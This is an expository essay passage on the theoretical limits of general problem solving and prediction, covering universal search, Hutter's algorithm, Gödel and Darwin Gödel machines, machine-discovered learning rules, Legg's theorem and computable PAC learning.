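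Chomp does not benefit in this way because, although the search would reach the one-line program for the 1001 by 1003 bar fairly early, no one knows a quick way to check that the program's bite wins. The search also never stops if a problem has no solution, so it would test programs forever on the Königsberg bridge problem, on which GPS failed.

The times below show how the factor affects running time on a machine that makes 10^18 steps a second. They assume that the successful program needs only a single step, including the check.

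| Length of the program | Factor | Time for the search |
|---|---|---|
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10^18 | about 1 second |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | about 14 days |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10^30 | about 40,000 years |
| 120 bits | 1.3 × 10^36 | about 42 billion years |

A hundred bits are enough for about twelve characters of ordinary text. Few useful programs are that short.

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory of prediction by programs, proposed a way to shrink the factor. According to Chedid, he argued that people don't start from scratch on each new problem and that a machine shouldn't either. It could keep its earlier solutions and let new programs call them by short names. If a 100-bit program consists of four parts that the machine has already found, and its library holds sixteen solutions, four bits can name any of them. Sixteen bits then describe the whole program, and the factor falls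 from about 10^30 to 65,536. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) describes a later program by Jürgen Schmidhuber that solves some problems first, then looks for better solvers while it works on new ones and switches to any it finds.

With this addition, universal search can learn. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, give a theorem for how much past data can speed up the search. In the best case, each bit of information that the data share with the solution halves the search time, so twenty shared bits would make the search about a million times faster.

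### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Some problems, such as multiplying two large matrices (tables of numbers), have precise answers but no quick check. The obvious way to check a proposed product is to multiply the matrices again, and Levin search would have to do this for every candidate. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaces checking each answer with proving that the program is correct.

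Hutter's algorithm starts from a formal specification of the problem, which may be a slow program that is known to work. It then runs three processes side by side:

- The first process has 10% of the computing time. It goes through all proofs in a formal system of logic, in order, and looks for proofs that some program always gives the same results as the specification and never exceeds a stated time bound. It puts each such program on a list with its bound.
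- The second process, also with 10%, computes what the bounds on the list come to for the problem at hand and keeps track of the program with the lowest one. A bound might be a formula such as 2n³ steps for matrices with n rows, which is quick to evaluate.
- The third process has the remaining 80%. It runs the most promising program for one step, then starts again with two steps, four, eight and so on, changing to a better program whenever the second process has found one. When a program finishes, the whole algorithm stops and prints the result.

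Hutter proved that this takes at most 5 times as long as the proven time bound of any program that the first process can find, plus two further terms. The factor of 5 comes from the third process. If the best program has a bound of t steps, the last run may need up to 2t steps, and all the runs together then take fewer than 4t. At 80% of the machine's speed, 4t steps take as long as 5t steps at full speed.

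The usual method of multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ steps, and faster methods are known. If an even faster one exists, with a proof that it works and an easily computed bound on its running time, Hutter's algorithm already runs within a factor of 5 of that bound when n is large enough, even though nobody has discovered the method.

But the two other terms are enormous. One covers the search for the proof and does not depend on the size of the problem. It is 40 × 2^(L+1), multiplied by a quantity of the order of L², where L is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, this term exceeds 10^302 steps even without the L² factor. A machine that had performed 10^18 steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^36. The other term is the time needed to compute the bound, multiplied by a constant that grows exponentially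 with the lengths of the program and the bound. Hutter calls the constants tremendous, but points out that researchers have used Levin search successfully, with care, despite its own large factor.

Chedid's 2017 paper proposes a variation meant to avoid the additive constant. It claims a running time proportional to the program's own bound times a factor of order L². The derivation assumes that the search ends within the program's own running time. But the algorithm examines proofs of length L only in rounds of at least 2^L steps, so the search still takes exponential time, which is negligible only if the program itself is slow enough.

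The need for a proven time bound is also a restriction. Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program there is another that is much faster on large inputs. Hutter avoids this difficulty by ignoring programs that come without proofs. Other problems have provably correct programs but no good time bound that is easy to compute. The algorithm can then use a program's actual running time as the bound, but the factor is astronomical again instead of 5. Many problems that people face, such as writing a good speech, have no formal specification, and Hutter concedes that the theorem does not help with these at all.

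### Two ideals that no machine can compute

Solomonoff had earlier used the same weighting of programs to define an ideal form of prediction. Solomonoff induction gives a weight of 2^-l to each program of l bits whose output begins with the data seen so far, then predicts the continuation with the most total weight. If a 20-bit program continues 010101 with a 0, and the only other program that fits is a 30-bit one that continues with a 1, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of 0.

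The definition is exact, but no machine can carry it out. To find the weights, a machine would have to determine which programs will eventually print more and which will run forever without doing so, and Turing's work of 1936 rules out a general method for this. Running the programs for longer gives better estimates, but the machine cannot determine how close they are to the true weights. Shane Legg later proved that any computable predictor must itself be complex to succeed on a wide range of sequences.

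Hutter's AIXI extends Solomonoff induction from prediction to action. It considers every program that could be producing what it observes, giving shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the greatest expected future reward. Like Solomonoff induction, it cannot be computed, so it defines ideal behaviour without giving a constructive procedure. Hutter also defined a computable version that does at least as well as any agent limited to time t and size l. This version takes about t × 2^l steps, where 2^l is the same kind of factor as in Levin search.

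### The Gödel machine

Levin's and Hutter's algorithms never change, so they cannot remove the parts of themselves that cause the huge delays. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which acts in the world and receives rewards, and a proof searcher. The proof searcher works from axioms that describe the computer's hardware, the machine's initial program, whatever is known about the environment, and the costs and rewards of actions. The axioms also define the machine's utility, typically the total reward expected over the rest of its life. The searcher tries out pairs of new code and proofs until it finds a proof that switching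 to the new code immediately leads to higher utility than keeping the current program. The machine then switches to that code.

The proof has to show that making the present rewrite is worth more than leaving the program alone and continuing to search, which might turn up a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is the best possible one, given the axioms and the machine's resources. The proof must also account for the resources that the rewrite itself uses. If new code would save ten seconds over the machine's remaining run time but take twenty seconds to install, the required proof does not exist.

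The requirement of proof limits the machine. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, so a rewrite may be useful even if the machine can never prove that it is. In some contrived environments, the machine can never prove any rewrite useful. A machine with limited time and memory also misses every improvement whose proof is too long to find within those limits.

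The more practical difficulty is that no one can derive the consequences of most useful changes from axioms. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programming assistant built on a language model. A new tool for testing code would seem to help the assistant, but a tool that suits one setup may confuse it in another. To prove that the tool helps, the machine would have to derive from axioms how a trained network will behave on tasks the network has not seen.

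Schmidhuber was not worried by the limits of proof, because he thought people could not do much either with a rewrite whose usefulness cannot be proved. This is hard to accept as a description of engineering, since programmers adopt most improvements because the new version does better in tests, and they rarely prove that it will keep doing so.

Such a machine remains within the limits of constructive procedures even though it can rewrite itself. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats the proof searcher and the proposed code as data that a fixed process transforms. The whole process is effective if the proof search, the execution of the code and the access to the environment are all effective. Turing had given much the same answer when he asked how a machine with complete rules could learn.

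### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues kept the idea of a self-rewriting program but replaced proof with testing. Their Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) rewrites a language model's harness, the software that manages the model's memory, tools and attempts. People wrote a simple first harness with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its weights stayed fixed.

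The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first holds only the original one. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, preferring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent examines records of its failures on a set of programming tasks, proposes a new feature, and writes it into a copy of its code. The system tests the new agent on ten tasks, and on more if it does well. The new agent joins the archive if it still works and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Because improving an agent is itself a programming task, an agent that becomes better at programming should also become better at improving agents.

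After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in Python software, while the original agent solved 20%. In a second experiment, on a benchmark called Polyglot with tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38%. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the system picked its best agents by their scores on the same tasks. On the full set of Polyglot tasks, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

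The changes were the kind that a human programmer might make. The agents learned to replace a particular piece of text in a file, whereas the original agent had to rewrite the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one. In rounds 4 and 56, a new agent scored lower than its parent but later had descendants that outscored every earlier agent.

The full system ended with higher scores than two variants of it. In one, the original agent made all the changes, and scores rose at first but soon levelled off. In the other, the system kept only its latest version, and a bad change made all later improvements harder.

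The best evidence that the improvements are general comes from tests with models and benchmarks the search had not used. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the final harness solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% for the original. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the figures were 33% and 23%. The agent developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, about twice the original agent's score, but the agent developed on Polyglot solved 24.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the original. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and produced an agent comparable to the best open-source agent written by hand.

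Unlike a proof, testing gives no assurance about the long run. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), tries to recover part of that assurance by rating an agent on its descendants' performance as well as its own. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's designers proved that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true value of this rating could do what the Gödel machine does. A real system, however, has only estimates of that value.

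The DGM also could not change the hand-written step that turned records of failures into instructions for the next improvement, and this step was designed for programming. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the step part of the code that an agent can rewrite. They tested the new system, DGM-H, on two tasks outside programming: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing a reward function to teach a simulated four-legged robot to raise its body as high as possible.

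| System | Predicting acceptance | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM, with the fixed step rewritten by hand for each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| DGM-H | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| DGM-H, with the original agent making all changes | 0.0 | 0.213 |

The figures are medians over five runs. The zeros exaggerate the progress on the first task, because the initial agent scored 0.0 for failing to put its answers in the required format, regardless of how well it could judge the papers. DGM-H did not differ significantly from the version that people had adapted by hand, so the experiment shows that a machine could take over this part of the engineers' work, but not that it does the work better. On programming tasks, DGM-H improved about as much as the DGM.

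Some of what the system had learned about making improvements carried over to another subject. After runs on papers and robots, the agents could produce much better graders of olympiad mathematics, while the original agent produced almost no improvement in 50 attempts. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the process is unbounded or speeds itself up. They also point out that any such system risks a regress, because a fixed program that improves the improver only moves the hand-written part up a level. In their main experiments, the language model, the tasks, the tests and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed.

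### A learning rule found by machine

The DGM changes the software around a trained model. A team at Google DeepMind had a machine search for the learning algorithm itself, in this case one for reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour, much like Turing's child machine. Researchers usually write the rule for these adjustments as an equation. In DQN, a standard method, the agent estimates how much reward each action will bring. After acting, it moves its estimate for that action towards the reward it has just received plus the reward it expects from the situation it has reached.

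In *disco rl*, the project page for their *Nature* article, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe replacing the equation with a second neural network, the meta-network. It takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change. At first its numbers are random, so its output is useless. Many agents learn from it at once, each in its own game. The researchers' program then measures how well the agents perform and calculates how a small change in the meta-network would have improved the results. After many repetitions, the meta-network becomes a learning rule that can train new agents.

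The agents also make some predictions with no preassigned meaning, so that the meta-network can learn how to use them. Oh and colleagues later found that these predictions carry information about upcoming events, such as large rewards and how uncertain the agent's choices will be.

The team trained a rule called Disco57 on 57 Atari games and then applied it, unchanged, to two families of games that were not used in training, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added these families to the training games to produce Disco103, which they tested on three further games, including the dungeon game NetHack. They report that the rules matched or outperformed the best existing methods on several difficult benchmarks, and that more varied training games led to better rules. The search took a lot of computation. Disco57 needed about 600 million steps in each Atari game, or about 34 billion in all, and Disco103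 took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's specialised processor cores.

Later tests of Disco103 by outsiders have had mixed results. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, used it to train small networks on six tasks for four million steps each. It beat DQN on two Atari games, with 874 points to 409 in Qbert and 441 to 389 in Seaquest, but lost on the other four tasks. The rule had developed under very different conditions, with DeepMind training larger agents on images for much longer.

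Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, examined how the rule uses the memory it keeps between adjustments. In a simple game of catching a falling object, agents learned well when Luo multiplied all rewards by any factor from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo erased the memory after every adjustment, they learned well only with factors from 1 to 1,000. The memory therefore helps the rule work when rewards are very small.

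Luo also found that Disco103's agents recovered better than DQN's after a sudden reversal of the controls, but that this advantage disappeared when both methods stored the same amount of past play.

Gaspard also tried to automate the choice of training games. A new meta-network learned from sixteen games generated by random neural networks, instead of games designed for human players. The resulting rule did better than its untrained starting point on all 26 games in the study, including six that people had designed. It scored below DQN on all six of these and below Disco103 on five. Gaspard still had to design the family of random games, and used a variant of DQN to select the ones worth learning from.

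People therefore still supplied the following parts of each system.

| System | What the machine produced | What people wrote or chose |
|---|---|---|
| DGM | new tools and ways of working for the agent | the first agent, the step that writes instructions, the archive and the choice of parents, the tests, the language model's training |
| DGM-H | the same, plus new ways of proposing changes | the first agent, the choice of parents, the tasks and tests, the language model's training |
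| DiscoRL | the numbers in the meta-network | the design of the agents and the meta-network, the games and their rewards, the method for improving the meta-network |
| GREMLIN | the numbers in a new meta-network | the same as for DiscoRL, with a generator and a filter in place of the games |

Disco103 is a file that anyone can download and run, so it is a constructive procedure for learning. But no one wrote it from an understanding of why it works, and Luo had to study it by experiment. The claim that people can write down a learner therefore needs qualifying, because in this case they wrote a procedure that found the learner.

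### Does an unusable procedure count?

Levin search is a constructive procedure. Chedid's version fits in about ten lines and will eventually solve any checkable problem that has a computable solution, including kinds of problem that nobody had thought of in 1973. Its long running time does not make it less correct. General problem solving can therefore arguably be written down in principle, at least for problems with a precise specification.

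But if running time does not matter, Levin's method is unnecessary, because a simpler program that lists every possible answer and checks each one solves the same problems. Achille and Soatto observe that such a program could prove theorems without having studied any mathematics. They regard such exhaustive search as the opposite of intelligence and call a system that relies on it a savant. In their view, the purpose of learning is to save time, so a solver should be measured by its success per unit of time.

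A defender of Levin search can reply that, for long answers, its time bound is much lower than that of listing every possible answer. Suppose a problem has n-bit answers and a 100-bit program can find and check the right one in n steps. Listing all the answers takes up to 2^n steps, while Levin search takes at most about 2^100 × n. But Levin search has the lower bound only from n = 107 onwards, where its bound is already more than four million years on the machine that runs 10^18 steps a second.

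The objection from time is the more convincing one, because the ability to solve problems normally means solving them while the answer is still useful. A machine that may need 40,000 years to find a program that runs for one step is not competent in any way its users could notice. Universal search proves that a written procedure for all checkable problems is logically possible, but the problem of finding good programs early in the search remains.

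Levin search favors programs only for being short. The DGM could more than double its score with 80 new agents because a language model trained on a great deal of human code proposed the changes. Random strings of the same length would almost never have run. Solomonoff expected a machine to save time this way, by drawing on solutions it already had, but in the DGM most of those solutions came from the language model's training, and no one wrote them down as a procedure.

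## Legg's theorem: strong predictors exist but cannot be simple

Universal search is short to write down but takes far too long to run. Solomonoff induction learns every pattern that a program can produce, but it cannot be computed. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg (2006) proved that no computable method can be almost as general as Solomonoff induction and still be simple. Very general computable predictors exist, but to learn every sequence that programs up to a given length can produce, a predictor must be about that long itself. Past a certain level of generality, nobody can prove that a particular predictor has reached that level.

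The result is relevant to problem solving because an agent that seeks reward has to predict which actions will bring it. Legg concludes that the same limits apply to reinforcement learning.

### What it means to learn a sequence

Legg considers infinite sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can print. A predictor is a program that takes any finite string of 0s and 1s, always halts, and returns a 0 or 1 as its prediction of the next symbol. It learns to predict a sequence if every prediction is right from some point on, even if nobody knows when that point has come. The predictor may use unlimited time, memory and data.

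For any number n, the class C_n contains every sequence that some program of at most n bits can print. These are the sequences with a Kolmogorov complexity of at most n bits. Legg asked how long a predictor must be to learn every sequence in C_n.

No short predictor can learn every sequence in C_n when n is large, although some complex sequences have simple predictors. If a sequence starts with a million coin tosses and then contains only 0s, a predictor that always answers 0 makes about half a million mistakes, all of them during the tosses. A single short program can also learn any sequence that repeats one block forever, however long and irregular the block is.

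### The defeating sequence

For every predictor there is a sequence on which it is always wrong. The first symbol is the opposite of the prediction the predictor makes before it has seen anything. Each later symbol is the opposite of its prediction after seeing all the earlier symbols. A program can generate this sequence, so the sequence is computable.

One simple predictor guesses whichever symbol has appeared more often so far, and 0 if there is a tie. The sequence that defeats it always continues with the opposite of its guess. The counts start tied, so it guesses 0 and the sequence begins with 1. Then 1 is ahead, so it guesses 1 and the next symbol is 0. This ties the counts again, so the sequence repeats 1, 0 forever. A predictor that always guesses the opposite of the last symbol gets every symbol of this sequence right after the first. But that predictor also has a sequence that defeats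 it, as does a combination of the two.

| Predictor | Its defeating sequence | A simple rule that learns the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| the majority so far, 0 on ties | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 ... | the opposite of the last symbol |
| the opposite of the last symbol, starting with 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 ... | the majority so far |
| whichever of these two has made fewer mistakes, the majority rule if they are level | 1 1 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 ... | the opposite of the symbol three places back |

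A predictor that makes random choices does no better. The program that writes the sequence can simulate the predictor, estimate the chance of each answer, and write the less likely symbol, so the predictor is right at most about half the time.

The defeating sequence is also hardly more complex than the predictor. The program that prints it consists of the predictor and a fixed piece of code that runs the predictor and reverses each prediction. If that code takes 100 bits, a 500-bit predictor fails on a sequence with a complexity of at most 600 bits.

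The philosopher Hilary Putnam used the core of this argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, presents it as a conflict between requiring a universal prediction method to eventually pick up every computable pattern and requiring the method itself to be computable.

The argument also applies to computable approximations of Solomonoff induction. A machine that keeps improving its estimates must eventually stop and predict. Sterkenburg points out that if a program determines when it stops, the whole is an ordinary predictor, so some sequence defeats it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) uses this against people who defend the method both because it converges on the truth and because machines can approximate it.

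### A predictor with one missing number

Legg proved that for every n some predictor learns all of C_n. Some programs of at most n bits go on printing symbols forever, while others stop or fall silent after a while. Let h be the number of those that print forever, and write h into the predictor as a constant. After k symbols of the sequence, the predictor works as follows:

1. It runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 symbols.
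2. It discards any of these h programs whose first k symbols differ from the sequence so far.
3. It takes the first remaining program in a fixed order and answers with that program's next symbol. If no program remains, it gives a fixed answer.

Only finitely many programs stop printing, so their outputs have a maximum length. Once k exceeds that length, the h programs in step 1 are exactly the ones that print forever. One of them prints the sequence being predicted. Any that prints a different sequence eventually differs from it, and the predictor then discards that program. Once it has discarded all such programs, its predictions are always right.

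Suppose there were only three programs. A prints 010101... forever, B prints 0 forever, and C prints 0100 and then keeps running without printing anything more, so h is 2. The predictor has to learn A's sequence. After 010, A and C may be the first to print four symbols. Both match 010, and if C comes first in the order, the predictor wrongly predicts 0. C never prints a fifth symbol, so for every later prediction the predictor waits for A and B, discards B, and predicts correctly.

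The method fails if the predictor uses the wrong value of h. If it used 3, it would wait forever for C's fifth symbol. If it used 1 and B were the fastest program, it would soon find no match and give the same answer every time.

There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of at most n bits, so h takes about n + 1 bits to write, plus 2 log₂(n + 1) bits to mark where it ends. For n = 1,000, this comes to about 1,021 bits. The code for the three steps adds a fixed amount.

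The proof is non-constructive because it gives no way to find h. For n = 1,000, at least one of some 2^1001 candidate predictors works, but the proof does not identify it. The 1001 by 1003 Chomp bar presents a similar difficulty, but working backwards from the end of the game would eventually find its winning bite, whereas no program can compute h for every n.

### Why the predictor must be long

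The lower bound follows from the defeating sequence. Suppose a predictor learns every sequence in C_n. It does not learn its own defeating sequence, so that sequence lies outside C_n and has a complexity above n. The defeating sequence's complexity exceeds the predictor's by at most a constant, the length of the code that reverses the answers. The predictor's complexity must therefore be greater than n minus that constant. For example, if the reversing code takes 100 bits, a predictor that learns all sequences of complexity up to 1,000 bits must itself have a complexity above 900 bits.

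The shortest predictor for C_n is therefore between about n and n + 2 log₂ n bits long, apart from constants, and almost all of those bits specify h.

The bound also shows why no program can compute h. If a 5,000-bit program could compute h from n, combining it with the three steps and a value of n would give a predictor for C_n. For n = 1,000,000, that predictor would need only the 5,000 bits, the fixed code and about thirty bits to write n, far fewer than the roughly one million bits the bound requires.

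Legg also proved that some individual sequences can be learned only by long predictors. The proof extends the construction in the last row of the table to a predictor that follows whichever program shorter than n bits has made the fewest mistakes so far. Every one of those programs keeps making mistakes forever on the sequence that defeats this predictor, just as 1 1 0 0 0 1 1 1 ... defeats both the majority rule and the rule of opposites. No predictor shorter than n bits can therefore learn the sequence, and Legg points out that a longer predictor cannot get the information it needs by watching the sequence.

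### The limit on proof

Legg also showed that, beyond some value of n, nobody can use mathematics to find a strong predictor and prove that it works. The argument resembles Gregory Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, which Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, describe as limiting any formal system's ability to prove the Kolmogorov complexity of strings beyond some length.

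Suppose a consistent formal system of logic can express the claim "this predictor learns all of C_n". A program can search the system's proofs for one that establishes this claim about some predictor, then print that predictor and halt. The program contains the axioms and the search code, which have a fixed length, and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits. If the search succeeded, this short program would be a description of a predictor for C_n. But such a predictor has no description much shorter than n bits. For large enough n, the system therefore cannot prove the claim about any predictor, although predictors that learn all of C_n exist.

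Legg put the limit "in the order of 1000" bits for reasonable choices of formal system and computer. The programs whose output such a predictor has to learn are therefore no longer than a line or two of text.

Legg concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour". Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) later wrote in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, a report on the same theorems, that there is "no hope" for a general, implementable algorithm that can learn any computable data.

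The theorem rules out a proof that a predictor works, but someone might have a working predictor without being able to prove that it works. The limit also depends on the axioms. If an oracle revealed the value of h for n = 5,000 and mathematicians adopted it as an axiom, they could prove that the three-step predictor works for that n. This would lengthen their axioms by about 5,000 bits.

Experiments cannot show whether a predictor has learned a sequence either, because it may make any finite number of mistakes and still learn the sequence, and any finite run of successes may be followed by more mistakes. They can show only that the predictor has done well on the data so far. The Darwin Gödel Machine likewise supports only a weaker claim, because it replaced proofs of improvement with test scores.

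### Which sequences are hard

The hard sequences in Legg's proof are very slow to compute. He showed this with a single short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program can print the kth symbol in fewer than 2^k steps, for all large enough k. After seeing k symbols, the predictor runs every program of at most k bits for 2^(k+1) steps each. It keeps the programs whose output matches the sequence so far and includes at least one more symbol, then predicts the next symbol from the first of these in a fixed order. Once k is large enough, a program that generates the sequence falls within both the length and time limits. The predictor rejects programs earlier in the order once they stop producing output or print a symbol that doesn't match.

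This predictor does not require a value of h, and no part of it depends on the complexity of the sequence. It is fully constructive but very slow. On a machine that runs 10^18 steps per second, predicting the next symbol takes about 5 seconds after 30 symbols and about 160,000 years after 50.

A sequence that the predictor fails to learn must exceed the time limit again and again. If the hundredth symbol exceeds it, computing that symbol takes at least 2^100 steps, or 40,000 years on the same machine. Nobody could produce enough of such a sequence to set it as a problem. Legg notes that an even faster-growing limit, such as 2^(2^k), would also work.

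So the problems people care about probably do not lie in this class. A day's weather takes only a day to happen, and the next sentence of a conversation usually comes within seconds. Sterkenburg notes that nature may not be computable at all. In that case no predictor could learn all its patterns, which would be a bigger problem than the length of predictors.

The defeating sequence matters more in practice than the hard class. Reversing a prediction takes hardly longer than making it, so a predictor that spends a second on each symbol fails on a sequence that takes little more than a second per symbol to produce. In a guessing game, an opponent with a copy of the predictor can therefore win every round. A good cipher poses a related problem. It quickly turns a 128-bit key into a long stream of symbols. Legg's slow predictor would eventually learn the stream, but cryptographers rely on the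 belief that no fast program can predict it without the key. The obstacle here is running time, as it was for universal search. Legg suggested limiting the running time of both the predictor and the program that generates the sequence, but admitted that this would be much harder to analyse.

Restricting the possible patterns makes prediction much easier. Legg and his co-authors describe a learner that keeps a weighted list of hypotheses, multiplies each weight by the probability the hypothesis gave to what happened, and predicts with the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions. If the true hypothesis is on the list with an initial weight of w, the expected total error over all time, on a standard measure of distance between probabilities, is at most the natural logarithm of 1/w, or about 6.9 for a weight of 1/1,024. If a program can list the hypotheses and compute their predictions,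 it can in principle approximate the average as closely as needed. The list is an inductive bias, and the error bound does not cover patterns outside it.

### Can training supply the missing bits?

A strong predictor is hard to write because nobody knows which bits it should contain. Its length alone is not much of an obstacle. A predictor for all sequences of up to a million bits needs about a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, and programmers have written far longer programs.

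Legg did not apply his theorem to trained systems, but it seems safe to infer that a trained network could meet his bound even if the program that trained it is short. The bound applies to the bits a predictor contains before it sees the sequence, wherever they came from. A short learning algorithm that has processed a large library can become a predictor with about as many bits as the library supplies. The inference does not settle whether training can produce general ability, which the Ingenia theorem rules out.

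The data must be complex for this to work. If a short program could have generated all the training data, the learner and its data together have a short description, and so does the trained network. AlphaGo Zero learned from games against itself, so its complexity cannot exceed the combined length of its code, its settings and the random numbers it used, however many parameters the network has.

The bits must also be the right ones. A million coin tosses provide enough bits to write down h for n close to a million, but they will almost certainly give a wrong value. Human writing contains a lot of information about the world but very little about which programs print forever, so training on it is unlikely to produce a predictor for all of C_n when n is large. It may still produce one that handles the far smaller set of patterns people encounter.

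### Classes that no program can learn

In statistical learning theory, too, some classes of rules are learnable even though no program can learn them. In the theory's standard model, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a learner receives random examples that an unknown rule from a known class has labelled yes or no, and must return a rule of its own. The class is learnable if some learner, given enough examples, very probably returns a rule that is nearly always right, whatever the true rule and the source of the examples. The learner may be any mathematical function from examples to rules, including one that no program can compute.

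By this definition, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "yes up to some number, no above it" have a VC dimension of 1. They can label any single point either way, but no such rule labels 3 "no" and 5 "yes".

In 2020 Agarwal and colleagues added the requirement that the learner be a program. *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (2024) places this requirement between the statistical definition, which sets no computational limits, and efficient learning, which also requires polynomial time. The requirement excludes some classes that are learnable under the statistical definition. *Find a witness or shatter* (2023) describes an example from Agarwal and colleagues in which every rule labels exactly two points positive, but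 no program can learn the class by returning one of the class's own rules.

One can build such a class from Turing machines, with one rule for each machine that eventually halts. The rule labels yes an even number that encodes the machine and an odd number that encodes how many steps the machine takes to halt, and it labels every other number no. The VC dimension is at most 2 because no rule labels three numbers yes. If machine 17 halts, a learner given many copies of the number for machine 17, labeled yes, must return the rule for that machine. If the learner returns anything else, machine 17 never halts. A program that learned this class could therefore determine which machines halt, which Turing proved no program can do.

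A learner that may return rules from outside the class avoids this problem, because it can say yes to the points it has seen labelled yes and no to all others. But *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (2022) confirms that another class, whose rules a program can recognise, is learnable by the statistical definition and has no computable learner, even one that may return rules from outside the class. The paper also shows that no program can tell from the description of a class whether it has a computable learner.

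*Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes* (2024) lists exact conditions for computable learning. A class has a computable learner of the freer kind exactly when, for some number d, a program can take any d + 1 points and output a labelling that no rule in the class produces. A finite VC dimension only guarantees that such a labelling exists, and for some classes no program can always find one. For the class built from halting machines, the program can simply output "yes, yes, yes" for any three points.

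### Learnability that set theory cannot decide

For some problems, the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC), on which most of mathematics rests, do not determine whether a learner exists. Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues found the first example in *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (2017), and their work became widely known in 2019 under the title "Learnability can be undecidable".

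In their problem, a learner receives random points between 0 and 1 from an unknown source and has to return a finite set that will contain nearly as many of the future points as any finite set could. This would be easy if the points were whole numbers. The learner could return every number up to the largest one it had seen, and after 99 points the chance that the next one exceeds them all would be at most 1 in 100.

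There are too many points between 0 and 1 to number them like this. Set theorists call the size of the whole numbers aleph-0 and the next larger infinite sizes aleph-1, aleph-2 and so on. If the continuum hypothesis is true, the points between 0 and 1 have size aleph-1 and can be ordered so that each has only countably many others before it, so it is possible to number those. The learner can then take the latest sample point in this ordering, number the points before it, and return the ones up to the highest number that occurs in the sample. Each further aleph requires one more such round.

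A learner exists if and only if the number of points is below aleph-omega, the first size larger than all of aleph-0, aleph-1, aleph-2 and so on. If the axioms are consistent, they do not determine whether it is, so they can neither prove nor refute that the problem is learnable.

Readers can easily confuse "undecidable" here with Turing's use of the word. Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, reserves it for questions that no machine can answer in finite time and calls the new result "independence". *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis* (2019) goes further and argues that the problem is "not undecidable at all", because no algorithm solves it. Even under the continuum hypothesis, the learner that exists is a function that relies on an ordering nobody has written down, so there is no constructive procedure either way.

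A newer example involves a much simpler class. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) studies a learner that receives only examples labelled yes and must return a rule from the class. The class is built from a huge set A and an infinite list of extra points called markers. Each rule assigns yes either to a single point or to all of A and exactly one marker. If the sample contains several points of A and no marker, the learner has to guess the marker. If the marker it picks is wrong and comes up often, its rule makes many errors.

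A learner that picks at random among 100 markers has only a 1 in 100 chance of picking any particular one. A deterministic learner has to vary its choice with the sample instead. When A is large enough, a theorem of Erdős and Rado guarantees an infinite subset of A on which the learner's choices never vary, and an adversary can draw the examples from that subset. The language model GPT-6-Pro suggested using this theorem. For an A of size aleph-omega, the axioms do not settle whether a deterministic learner exists.

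Sets of this size never occur in a computer. Every text, image or program is a finite string of symbols, and there are only countably many such strings. For countable sets, returning everything up to the largest number solves the 2017 problem. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra give three conditions that together determine whether a deterministic learner exists for their problem.

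## The Ingenia theorem: a claimed proof that learning cannot get there

Legg's theorem does not rule out a short learning program that becomes a strong predictor by processing enough of the right data. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim that this cannot work for human-like ability. They accept for the sake of argument that human cognition is a form of computation, so a program with human abilities exists. They then claim to prove that no practical method can find such a program from examples of human behaviour, a result they call the Ingenia theorem.

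### Dr Ingenia's task

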